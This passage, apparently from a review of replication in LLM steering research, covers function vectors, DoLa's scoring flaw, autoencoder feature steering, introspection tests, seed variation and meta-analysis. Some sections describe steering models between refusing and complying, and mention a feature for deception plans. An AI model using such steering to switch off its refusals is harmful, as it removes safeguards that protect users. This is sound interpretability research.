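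| Method | 50% of five-shot accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures overstate how well the methods work, because even the default row uses the best layer for each pair and the better of two head counts. The search tried eight head counts and eight strengths at every layer. In a model with 32 layers, that makes 2,048 combinations, all scored on the same 50 word pairs, so some of the rise from 20% to 52% is probably luck.

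Much of the difference between models is real. In GPT-J, one of the models in the original work, performance levelled off after about ten heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. Someone who copied the original number of heads would have wrongly reported that function vectors don't work for this task in Mistral.

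Reaching 90% of five-shot accuracy is hard for a single vector, and a user might accept less. But even after the search, 24% of pairs did not reach half of five-shot accuracy. These failures are the best evidence in the study, because a search this large would have found a working setting if there had been one close to those it tried.

Few patterns explained which models failed. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layers, heads, vocabulary and other design choices, and found none that predicted failure. Translation out of English was difficult in many of the models. Chat training tended to improve function vectors and weaken task vectors, so a result from a base model may be stronger or weaker in the chat version.

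### DoLa and the scoring error

The third method, DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers), adds no vector. It uses the fact that a researcher can apply the model's final step to an earlier layer and read off the next-token probabilities as if the model had stopped there. DoLa picks the earlier layer whose probabilities $q_{\text{early}}$ differ most from the final ones, $q_{\text{final}}$, and gives each plausible token $x$ the score

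$$F(x) = \log \frac{q_{\text{final}}(x)}{q_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

This favours tokens whose probability rose in the later layers, on the theory that factual knowledge enters the calculation late, so the tokens that gain most should be the true ones.

The original paper reported large gains on TruthfulQA for the first Llama models. It scored each multiple-choice answer by adding up $F$ over the answer's tokens, as if $F$ were a log-probability. Log-probabilities are never positive, but the values of $F$ all were, so each extra token raised an answer's total. This favored longer answers, and the right answer in TruthfulQA is often the longest.

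For example, suppose a true answer has eight tokens with log-probabilities of −0.5 each, and a false answer has four tokens with −0.6 each. The totals are −4.0 and −2.4, so the false answer scores higher. Adding 2 to every token's score changes the totals to 12.0 and 5.6, so the true answer now scores higher, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed. In practice, Da Silva and colleagues raised TruthfulQA scores just by adding a constant to the model's final logits, without using DoLa. Converting the scores into proper probabilities first removes the problem, because a constant added to every logit then cancels out.

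The results for Llama 7B show how much the error mattered. The three measures are how often the model ranks the single right answer first, the share of the total score that goes to right answers, and how well right answers rank above wrong ones.

| Llama 7B | First measure | Second measure | Third measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DoLa | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| DoLa, original scoring | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
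| DoLa, corrected scoring, original cut-off for plausible tokens | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| DoLa, corrected scoring, best cut-off | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

Correct scoring removes nearly all of the gain at the original cut-off. Trying six cut-offs recovers some of it, and the rise from 0.25 to 0.32 is too large to be due to chance, even with six attempts. DoLa therefore probably helps Llama 7B, but at a different cut-off from the original.

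Comparing the final layer with an early one helped hardly any other model. Among the nine others, only Pythia 6.9B gained much on TruthfulQA, and it lost three percentage points on FACTOR, a test of choosing the true continuation of a news text. On the first TruthfulQA measure, five models did not change and three got worse. Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.44 to 0.39. In most models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers stayed low and then jumped at the same layer, so the comparison could not separate them.

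Finding the error required checking the scoring, which was biased towards long answers. Rerunning the original code would have reproduced the error, and testing more models might not have exposed it, because the same bias could have produced similar false gains in those models.

### Why two models can agree on which behaviours steer

Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. They ranked their datasets by steerability in Llama 2 7B Chat and in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, or 0.59 with changed prompts.

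This is compatible with the failures in *Steering off Course*, because a correlation ignores the overall size of the effect. The effect for model $m$ and behaviour $b$ has four parts:

$$y_{mb} = \mu + a_m + b_b + e_{mb}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how steerable the model is in general, $b_b$ is how steerable the behaviour is in general, and $e_{mb}$ is whatever is peculiar to the pair. If $e_{mb}$ varies equally in both models, the correlation between them is

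$$\rho = \frac{\text{var}(b)}{\text{var}(b) + \text{var}(e)}$$

The correlation does not depend on the model's own term, $a_m$, so two models can have a high correlation whether or not they are equally steerable. A study of only two models also cannot show how much $a_m$ varies among models in general.

The methods and tasks also differ. Tan and colleagues added vectors derived from contrasting answers and used only multiple-choice questions. Part of the correlation they found may come from this format, since both models were easier to steer towards some letters and words than others. Da Silva and colleagues tested whether a vector could replace worked examples, and found little consistency across tasks apart from the trouble with translation out of English.

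The correlation is most useful to replicators for choosing which behaviour to test first. A behaviour that steers well in one model is a good one to try in the next, and failing to steer it is more informative than failing to steer one that rarely works in any model. Refusal is an obvious candidate, since researchers have steered it in many models.

### Anthropic's features in Llama 3.1

Outsiders can't repeat the Golden Gate Bridge experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, so *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B. The paper used the public Llama Scope autoencoders, which have about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Anthropic's largest autoencoder had roughly a thousand times as many for a single layer.

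The replication began with a feature at layer 18 that an automatic labelling system had described as "mentions of coffee and related terms". The feature was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activity rose steadily across four sets of sentences ranging in topic from quantum physics to cappuccino. Steering also worked: the unsteered model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and the steered model completed it with coffee. With the sign reversed, the model stopped naming coffee as the Brazilian crop that is part of a Swedish breakfast. In this sense, the original finding replicated.

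Further tests gave less clear-cut results. Steering at early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering at late layers did little. The coefficient also had to suit the feature. The coffee feature needed 2, a grief feature 10, and a feature for phrases like "would have" 15. These coefficients aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because Templeton and colleagues held a feature at a multiple of its highest observed value, while Ronge and colleagues describe adding a multiple of the feature's ordinary output.

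Some labels were wrong. Another "coffee" feature, at layer 29, was active on the letters "coff" and therefore on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as exposure to hazards was also active on photographic exposure. In both cases, steering still matched what the feature responded to.

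The study consists mostly of single examples chosen to illustrate a point, so it can't show how often features fail. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a few easily found failures are enough to worry anyone who wants to use the method for safety. That argument is fair for safety uses, but the study is a weaker test of Anthropic's results because the model, the autoencoder and the labels all differed from Anthropic's.

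Some evidence suggests that the labels matter most. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that features steer much better when researchers label them with a different method from that of Neuronpedia, the website that supplied the labels for the Llama study. With the new labels, feature steering matched a standard finetuning method on the benchmark where it had earlier done badly. One reason, according to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), is that features that respond to a concept in the input are often poor at producing it in the output. Features that do produce it are much more effective for steering. That result comes only from Gemma 2 models.

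A researcher who repeats a feature steering result in a new model must first find the matching feature, and there may be dozens of candidates. Trying them all and reporting the best has the same problem as an unlimited search over layers. A fixed selection rule avoids this. For example, the researcher can pick the feature with the largest effect on one set of prompts and test only that feature on new prompts.

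### Asking a model whether it notices

In late 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a steering test called concept injection. The researcher adds a vector for a concept such as "oceans" to the model's activations and asks whether it detects an injected thought. If the model says yes and names the concept, this may be evidence that it can observe its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the strongest results in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Results across other models followed a complicated pattern that depended on their later training. *Introspection or entropy?* points out that Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials, even at the best layer and strength.

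Outside researchers can't inject concepts into Claude, so they have tested open models. Their results depend heavily on what counts as success. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* required the model both to report an injection and to name the concept, and found no effect. In other tests, large open models often detected something but named the wrong concept, most commonly "apple". *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports partial introspection in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has about one fiftieth as many parameters as the 405B model, so size alone doesn't explain which models pass.

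A null result also needs enough trials to be informative. A model with a true success rate of 20% will fail all ten of ten trials about 11% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, it takes 59 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

When a model says yes to a question about whether a thought has been injected, the answer may be a side effect of the injection. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by checking whether the same injection also makes the model more likely to say yes to unrelated factual questions. If it raises the logit for "yes" by 3 on both the introspection question and a geography question, a general shift toward "yes" explains the whole effect. The paper reproduces Anthropic's basic result in open models but concludes that they fail this kind of test. In a different experiment, on an open model with 32 billion parameters, answers to the control questions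 shifted less than answers to the introspection question, so a general tendency to say yes could not explain the whole effect.

Tests can also underestimate models, because developers often train chat models to deny having thoughts. Telling the 32-billion-parameter model how it might have access to its earlier states raised its detection rate to 39.2%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model that fails under one prompt may therefore pass under another.

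*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that the models it tested could not reliably tell an injection from an alteration of the input text. The paper suggests that the models detect that something is odd, but not specifically that someone has changed their internal states.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that the other explanations can account for much of what looks like introspection. He notes that the most plausible candidates for introspection are proprietary models that only their developers can test, and he reasonably thinks those developers now have to show that their models are different. Injection does change what many open models report, so the behaviour has replicated in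 part, but the interpretation of it as introspection has not.

### A model trained to reason

Many published steering vectors come from models that, unlike reasoning models, don't write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Liu and Sreedhar compared two closely related models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model. They measured how often each model gave the tempting wrong answer to 470 questions that invite errors such as ignoring base rates.

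On the three kinds of question where the models were most vulnerable, steering worked well in Llama. The rate of tempting answers rose steadily from 31% at strength 5 to 69% at strength −5, and no output was incoherent. In R1-Distill, the same procedure had no steady effect at any of four layers. At layer 31, the rate fluctuated within a range of 5 percentage points, yet a probe could distinguish the two kinds of answer from the model's activations.

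R1-Distill still gave many tempting answers on questions about base rates and about the probability of two events together, so a floor effect does not explain the failure. A floor effect would be a serious problem in another pair, the Instruct and Think versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The Instruct version gave tempting answers 19.6% of the time, but the Think version did so only 0.4% of the time, which leaves steering almost nothing to reduce in the Think version.

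The push may have been too weak for the new model. Liu and Sreedhar kept the scale fixed, and in a follow-up test that steered at the final answer, the push hardly changed the model's predictions. A long chain of thought also gives the model many chances to recover from a push. They claim only that one fixed recipe failed to carry over, and leave open that a rescaled push, steering at several layers or using autoencoder features might work. Until someone runs a larger search in R1-Distill, a developer shouldn't assume that a vector recipe from a chat model will work in its reasoning version.

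### Do larger models resist steering?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering with a single vector will fail as models become more capable. Steering that is too weak has no effect because the model recovers from it, and steering that is too strong makes the output incoherent. The author expects the range of usable strengths between the two to shrink until nothing is left.

In the main experiment, the author asked Gemma 3 models of several sizes what type of bird a caracara is (the correct answer is a falcon). The author tried to make them answer "owl" by steering with a vector built from the difference between "owl" and "hawk", and used five simple programming questions to measure the damage. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still write code, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The three smaller models showed the same trend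 on two further questions, about a capital city and a planet.

This is suggestive, but the experiment is very small, with three questions, one contrast for each, and one model family. The author suspects that false facts are especially hard to steer towards because larger models store facts more redundantly. That fits Bas and Novak's finding that steering strengthens dispositions better than it supplies knowledge. One commenter recommended steering more layers. Another tested a different method, which works through the model's weights, on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear decline.

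Steering has also worked in some large models. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested with at least 13 billion parameters, and were less stable in smaller ones. Anthropic's bridge feature worked in a production model, and one of its evaluation vectors changed the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. These results show that steering can still work in capable models, but not that it is as easy as in small ones, since Anthropic had far more skill and compute for finding good directions.

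A proper test of how model size affects steering would use at least four sizes from each of several families. For each size, the researcher would search for the best layer with the same budget, then find the lowest relative strength $r$ that produces the behaviour and the lowest that damages the text. Suppose these are 0.05 and 0.20 in a small model and 0.10 and 0.12 in a large one. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.2, leaving almost no usable range in the large model. Testing personality traits as well as false facts would show whether larger models are harder to steer in general or only harder to steer towards false claims.

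## Testing across seeds

Two teams using the same model, prompts and settings can measure different steering effects because their random choices differ. A seed fixes the random choices in one part of an experiment, so "we ran five seeds" can mean several things. Randomness affects steering results at four points, one of which, autoencoder training, matters only for feature steering.

| Source of chance | What to rerun | Cost of one rerun | What papers usually report |
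|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of the output | Generate new answers with the same vector and prompts | The generation only | One run, or a few seeds |
| Extraction | Draw new examples, compute a new vector, repeat the test | Seconds for a vector made by subtraction, about an hour for some trained ones, plus the test | One vector |
| Autoencoder training | Train a new autoencoder, find the feature again, repeat the test | Training on hundreds of millions of tokens or more | One autoencoder |
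| Model training | Train the model from new starting weights, extract a new vector, repeat the test | A whole training run, unless the developer has released several | One set of weights |

### What five output seeds measure

Chat models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can get different answers. Running the test with several output seeds shows how much this randomness changes the measured effect. If the model always takes the most probable token, or if the outcome is a logit difference, there is no sampling, so every seed gives the same result.

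Suppose three teams follow the same recipe, but each draws its own examples to build the vector. Each then measures the steering effect, in percentage points, with five output seeds:

| Team | Effect with each output seed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31, 29, 30, 32, 28 | 30 |
| B | 18, 21, 19, 20, 22 | 20 |
| C | 41, 39, 40, 38, 42 | 40 |

Team A's 95% interval, 28 to 32, is correct for its own vector but excludes the averages of both other teams. If team A ran 500 output seeds, the interval would narrow around 30, and the team still wouldn't learn that a new draw of examples could give 20 or 40. Its five runs also share one set of model weights and, in feature steering, one autoencoder, so team A can't tell from them how much either affects the result.

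Turner and colleagues checked their completions on two more seeds, which changed only the sampling of the output. They had picked their prompt pairs by hand, so a new seed could not change the pairs. The nearest equivalent would have been to try other pairs of words with the same meaning and report the results for all of them.

### Redrawing the extraction examples

For vectors made by subtraction, a replicator can predict how much two draws will differ. Let $\mu$ be the average difference between positive and negative activations over all possible pairs, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of those differences, summed over all the numbers in the vector. Two vectors built from separate samples of $N$ pairs then have a cosine similarity of about

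$$\cos(v_1, v_2) \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \tau^2/N}$$

Both vectors contain $\mu$, and each has its own sampling error, with a squared length of about $\tau^2/N$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the two errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $\mu$. If $\tau^2$ is ten times $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, the cosine similarity between the vectors is 0.50 with 10 pairs, 0.91 with 100 and 0.98 with 500. This fits the convergence that Braun and colleagues found with larger samples.

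*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar effects. A rerun with a different seed should therefore measure the vectors' effects as well as the angle between them.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors for Gemma 2 2B from groups of connected autoencoder features. Vectors from two random draws of contrasting examples had an average similarity of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. The steering effect was 0.175 for toxicity (standard deviation 0.011) and 0.073 for sycophancy (standard deviation 0.003). The connections between features, which explain where the vectors came from, were less stable than the vectors themselves, overlapping by 77% for toxicity and 58% for sycophancy.

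Two draws are too few to establish that the spread is small. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends to about 32 times the estimate with two draws, 2.9 times with five, and 1.8 times with ten.

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) drew ten samples, each with 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers, and made a steering vector from each. They scored each vector by the share of prompts on which it could switch the model between refusing and complying at one or more of the strengths tested. They call this share steerability, a term Tan and colleagues use for a slope. The ten scores ranged from 0.949 to 0.981 in Tülu 3 8B and from 0.929 to 0.965 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

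This is good evidence that refusal steering does not depend on a lucky draw of examples, at least with samples of this size. But the score makes draws look more alike than they might at a single strength, because a success at any one strength counts and most vectors score close to the maximum of 1.

Even this small spread matters when researchers compare methods. Two of Bodin and colleagues' methods for selecting better examples scored 0.979 in Tülu. That is above the average of 0.966 for random draws, but the best random draw scored 0.981. They report an error of 0.007 for the 0.979 score, which covers only the choice of test prompts. The range of the ten random draws suggests a standard deviation of about 0.010 from the choice of examples alone. Neither figure includes errors by the judge model or randomness in the output.

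Reruns also show how far a best result exceeds a typical one. In *Topological Steering*, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) ran their selected configuration five times and measured how well the vector separates the activations of harmful and harmless prompts. The gain over an ordinary difference of means averaged 0.0092, with a standard deviation of 0.0022. Their best result was 0.0127, 38% higher than the average. It remains unknown how much the model's behaviour would vary between reruns.

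Methods that train a vector or other intervention add another source of random variation, because training starts from random values and can produce different results. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 between seeds for its trained method. Some questions were easier to steer in one direction than the other, but over 500 runs only 8% of questions had the same easier direction across seeds. Someone with a single run could easily have mistaken such an asymmetry for a property of the model.

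The paper treats this variation as an engineering problem that better starting values could solve. Until someone solves it, a replicator should report every seed, including those where training failed. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a run takes about an hour on one A100 graphics processor, so twenty seeds take less than a day.

### Matching the features of two autoencoders

Autoencoder training also starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the seed for those weights. In Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only about 30% of their features.

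Counting shared features requires a way to match them, because feature 12 in one autoencoder has no particular relation to feature 12 in another. Each feature has a decoder direction, which is used for steering, and an encoder direction, which determines how strongly the feature responds to an input. Paulo and Belrose computed the cosine similarity between every feature in one autoencoder and every feature in the other. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one to maximize their total similarity.

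Here is a small invented example with three features in each autoencoder:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Features A1 and A2 are both closest to B1. The best one-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.90. With a threshold of 0.7, this assignment counts only A1 as shared, whereas matching each feature to its nearest neighbour would also count A2. In real autoencoders, the two methods give almost the same answer.

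Paulo and Belrose did the assignment separately for encoder and decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both assignments gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. A match this close is very unlikely to be chance, because in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, even the closest of 131,000 random directions would usually have a similarity below 0.1.

In the much smaller Pythia 160M, two autoencoders with 33,000 features shared 42% of them. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one autoencoder. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with autoencoder size. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features for each token, overlapped less than the older type that penalises large feature values.

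A feature with a convincing label may not reappear in another run. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted the feature's activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words.

These results could undermine claims about the method, such as that an autoencoder will supply a feature for a given behaviour, but not a claim about one published direction. The Golden Gate Bridge direction would still steer Claude 3 Sonnet even if a retrained autoencoder lacked it, because the model would be unchanged. A missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since another seed might have produced the feature.

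### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether the features that fail to reappear matter. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and counted how often each feature had a close match in the other 95. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in hardly any.

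Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. To allow for this difference, they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much more. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

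This is reassuring for most uses, but less so for rare behaviours. A feature that responds only to plans for deception might be active on one token in 100,000. Removing it would hardly change the average prediction error, even if it mattered a lot on that token.

The unstable features did not reappear individually, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. For example, the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are perpendicular to each other, and so are (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No axis in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any axis in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 would find no shared features, even though both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the seed often determines how an autoencoder divides up a region, while the region itself stays the same.

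### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs, in which case removing them would do different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in November 2026 with DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li removed a feature, recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output, and then removed the matched feature from another autoencoder and recorded the change $\delta'$. A pair passed if

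$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over a set of test images. A matched feature with the right effect at half the size would just pass.

| Model and layer | Features per autoencoder | Matched pairs that passed | Pairs with both similarities above 0.7 that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% |
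| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% |

Each row covers 2,560 pairs from five autoencoders. Almost no pair passed in the controls, which included autoencoders with random decoder directions and shuffled matches. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, so the usual threshold works well for ruling features out. It is less reliable for confirming a match, since 41% of the close pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2 failed.

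If the subspaces are reproducible, a mixture of several features should be able to replace a missing one. Li also tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the features in the second autoencoder. Among the pairs that were not close matches, at most 11 passed in any setting. However, the mixture had to match both the original feature's direction and when it was active, while steering with a fixed vector needs only the direction.

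For the same reason, features may carry over better for steering than for removal. Adding a fixed multiple of the decoder direction will have nearly the same effect for two features with nearly the same direction, regardless of when each is active. Clamping depends somewhat more on when a feature is active, but this makes little difference when the feature is clamped to ten times its highest natural value. Li's study did not involve language models or steering, so this idea still needs a direct test.

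### Making autoencoders more stable

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to reduce this variation by penalizing large weights during training. They tested the method on Pythia 70M with three seeds. The proportion of active features that met all the strict criteria for a match across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. A judge model rated steering successful in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%.

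The penalty raised the proportion of shared features from 2% to 35% partly by eliminating features. The autoencoders used for the steering test had 16,384 usable features without it and 1,699 with it, so the number of shared features rose only from about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable size, and that a smaller autoencoder without the penalty might do as well, but they did not test one.

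The steering gain is also uncertain. Of the 300 features sampled from the penalised autoencoder, 115 had no valid description and were left out. If all of those had failed, the success rate would have been 8.0%, which is not clearly different from 6.3%. The steering test used only one autoencoder of each kind, so it doesn't show whether the gain holds across seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and used the most frequently recurring ones as the starting point for a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. A replicator could skip the new autoencoder and steer only with features that recur across several separately trained ones.

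Training on less data to save compute can defeat the purpose of a rerun. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on smaller datasets with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the features strictly matched those of the largest run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction quality approached that of the largest run with much less data. A rerun on too little data could therefore look successful by reconstruction quality, the usual measure, but still lack the feature being tested, and the replicator might wrongly blame the seed.

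Small autoencoders also vary across seeds. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with only 16 features on differences between activations, to split one steering vector into separate concepts. When they repeated this with another seed, they found similar concepts, but the number of concepts and how finely the autoencoder divided them changed.

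### Training the model again

Training a language model involves random starting weights and usually a random order of data. Two runs of the same recipe therefore give two different models, and a steering effect found in one may be peculiar to it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for a finding about one model's internals to hold in another. He distinguishes five kinds of correspondence. He illustrates them with attention heads, and they extend naturally to steering vectors:

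| Correspondence | For an attention head | For a steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Heads in both models do the same job | The same recipe changes the same behaviour |
| Developmental | The heads form at the same point in training | The vectors start to work at the same point in training |
| Positional | The heads are at the same depth | The vectors work best at the same layer |
| Relational | The heads interact with other parts in the same way | The vectors act through the same kinds of later components |
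| Configurational | The heads' weights lie in the same region of weight space | The vectors point in the same direction |

Replicating a steering effect requires only functional correspondence. The other kinds of correspondence affect how a replicator should proceed, for example whether to reuse the original layer or search for a new one.

Trott tested developmental and positional correspondence on heads that attend to the previous token. He used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, because its developers have released nine training runs of each. The heads formed at about the same time in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes.

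The heads' position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. If steering vectors behave similarly, replicators should search again for the layer to steer, even when they use another run of the same model. Trott looked only at where the heads attend, and did not test whether they do the same job or whether steering works.

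*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether a steering vector from one training run works unchanged in another. McCann built vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one run of Pythia 70M and added them to the activations of other runs. The vectors changed those runs' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original run. This measure shows how much the predictions changed, but not whether the sentiment moved in the right direction.

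The runs seem to store similar information in different coordinates. When McCann applied an autoencoder from one run to the activations of another, it did worse at most layers than predicting the average activation. After he fitted a rotation between the two runs, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked completely random. If they are, a vector copied between runs of Pythia 70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions, would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with the correct direction, which is little better than a random control direction. A fair test therefore extracts a new vector in each run, as it would for unrelated models.

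Neither Trott nor McCann did this, and no published study seems to have extracted the same steering vector separately in many training runs of one model and compared the effects. None seems to have steered a language model with matched features from several autoencoders, or varied all four sources of chance in one experiment. We therefore don't yet know which source usually matters most.

Refusal and sycophancy are harder to test across seeds because researchers usually study them in chat models, and developers normally release only one version of each model. Researchers can partly work around this by repeating the chat training of one base model with several seeds, but this leaves out the randomness of the much longer pretraining. A simpler property such as sentiment can be tested on the nine public Pythia runs, and Trott ran his whole analysis of them on a 2022 laptop.

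## Measuring how much an effect varies

Suppose a replicator steers three models and measures effects of 55, 42 and 2 percentage points. Part of that spread is sampling error, because each figure comes from a limited number of prompts. The rest is heterogeneity, a real difference between the models. Medical researchers developed statistical methods to separate the two when combining clinical trials. Psychologists have run the largest experiments designed to measure heterogeneity directly, and their design would suit steering studies well.

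### One protocol, many laboratories

When two psychology laboratories get different results, the cause may be their participants, their procedures or chance. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), which reports the Many Labs 1 project, removed most of the differences in procedure. Teams tested thirteen published effects in one short computer session, which they ran on 36 samples of people. Every team used the same materials, apart from translations and small local changes, and participants saw nearly all the studies in random order. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated this approach on a larger scale, with protocols that had passed peer review before anyone collected data.

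| | Many Labs 1 | Many Labs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects tested | 13 | 28 |
| Samples | 36 | 125, each given about half of the effects |
| Participants | 6,344 | 15,305 |
| Effects that replicated | 10, and one more weakly | 15 |
| Intraclass correlation for the effect studied | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Intraclass correlation for the sample | 0.005 | 0.004 |

An intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation that a factor accounts for. A team's result therefore depended heavily on which effect it was studying and hardly at all on which team it was. Failures to replicate were also consistent across teams. In the original study, seeing an American flag made people's political views more conservative by half a standard deviation. The average effect in Many Labs 1 was 0.03 standard deviations, and no US sample showed a significant effect in the expected direction.

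But a low correlation for the sample doesn't rule out heterogeneity. One sample might show a large effect in one study and a small effect in another, and the two would cancel in that sample's average. Many Labs 2 therefore also tested each effect separately. Of the 28 effects, 11 varied between samples by more than chance would explain, and most of these were among the largest. The one that varied most was a link between the north of a city and wealth, which makes sense because rich people live in the north of some cities and the south of others.

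An effect can exist even if its size varies. When participants in Many Labs 1 estimated the population of Chicago, their answers moved towards a number they had just seen. This effect varied widely in size between the 36 samples, perhaps because some people knew more about Chicago, but it was significant in all of them.

Researchers often explain a failed replication by saying that the new sample lacked some condition the effect needs. For 12 of the effects in Many Labs 2, the original researchers or other experts had named such conditions in advance. Restricting the data to the most suitable samples made little difference for nine of these effects and clearly supported the experts' prediction for only one. This is a reason to be sceptical when someone attributes a failed steering replication to the model's architecture or size.

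A steering version of Many Labs would use the same extraction code, test prompts, judge and search budget in twenty or more models. The tests that Da Silva and colleagues ran on up to 36 models come closest. Their results suggest that steering effects vary much more between models than most of the psychological effects in Many Labs varied between samples, so the small variation in Many Labs is no reason to test fewer models.

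### The random-effects model

Let $y_k$ be the measured effect in setting $k$, out of $K$ settings, and let $s_k$ be its standard error. The random-effects model assumes that

$$y_k = \theta_k + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \theta_k \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim N(0, s_k^2)$$

Each setting has its own true effect $\theta_k$, and these effects have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The sampling error $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks as the researcher adds prompts, but $\tau$ doesn't. If $\tau$ is zero, every setting has the same true effect, and the model becomes the fixed-effect model. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012), in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*, point out that the fixed-effect model estimates one true effect, while the random-effects model estimates the mean of many.

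The first step is to test whether the results differ by more than sampling error. Cochran's $Q$ adds up the squared distances from a weighted mean, in which precise results count for more:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{s_k^2} \qquad \bar y = \frac{\sum w_k y_k}{\sum w_k} \qquad Q = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k (y_k - \bar y)^2$$

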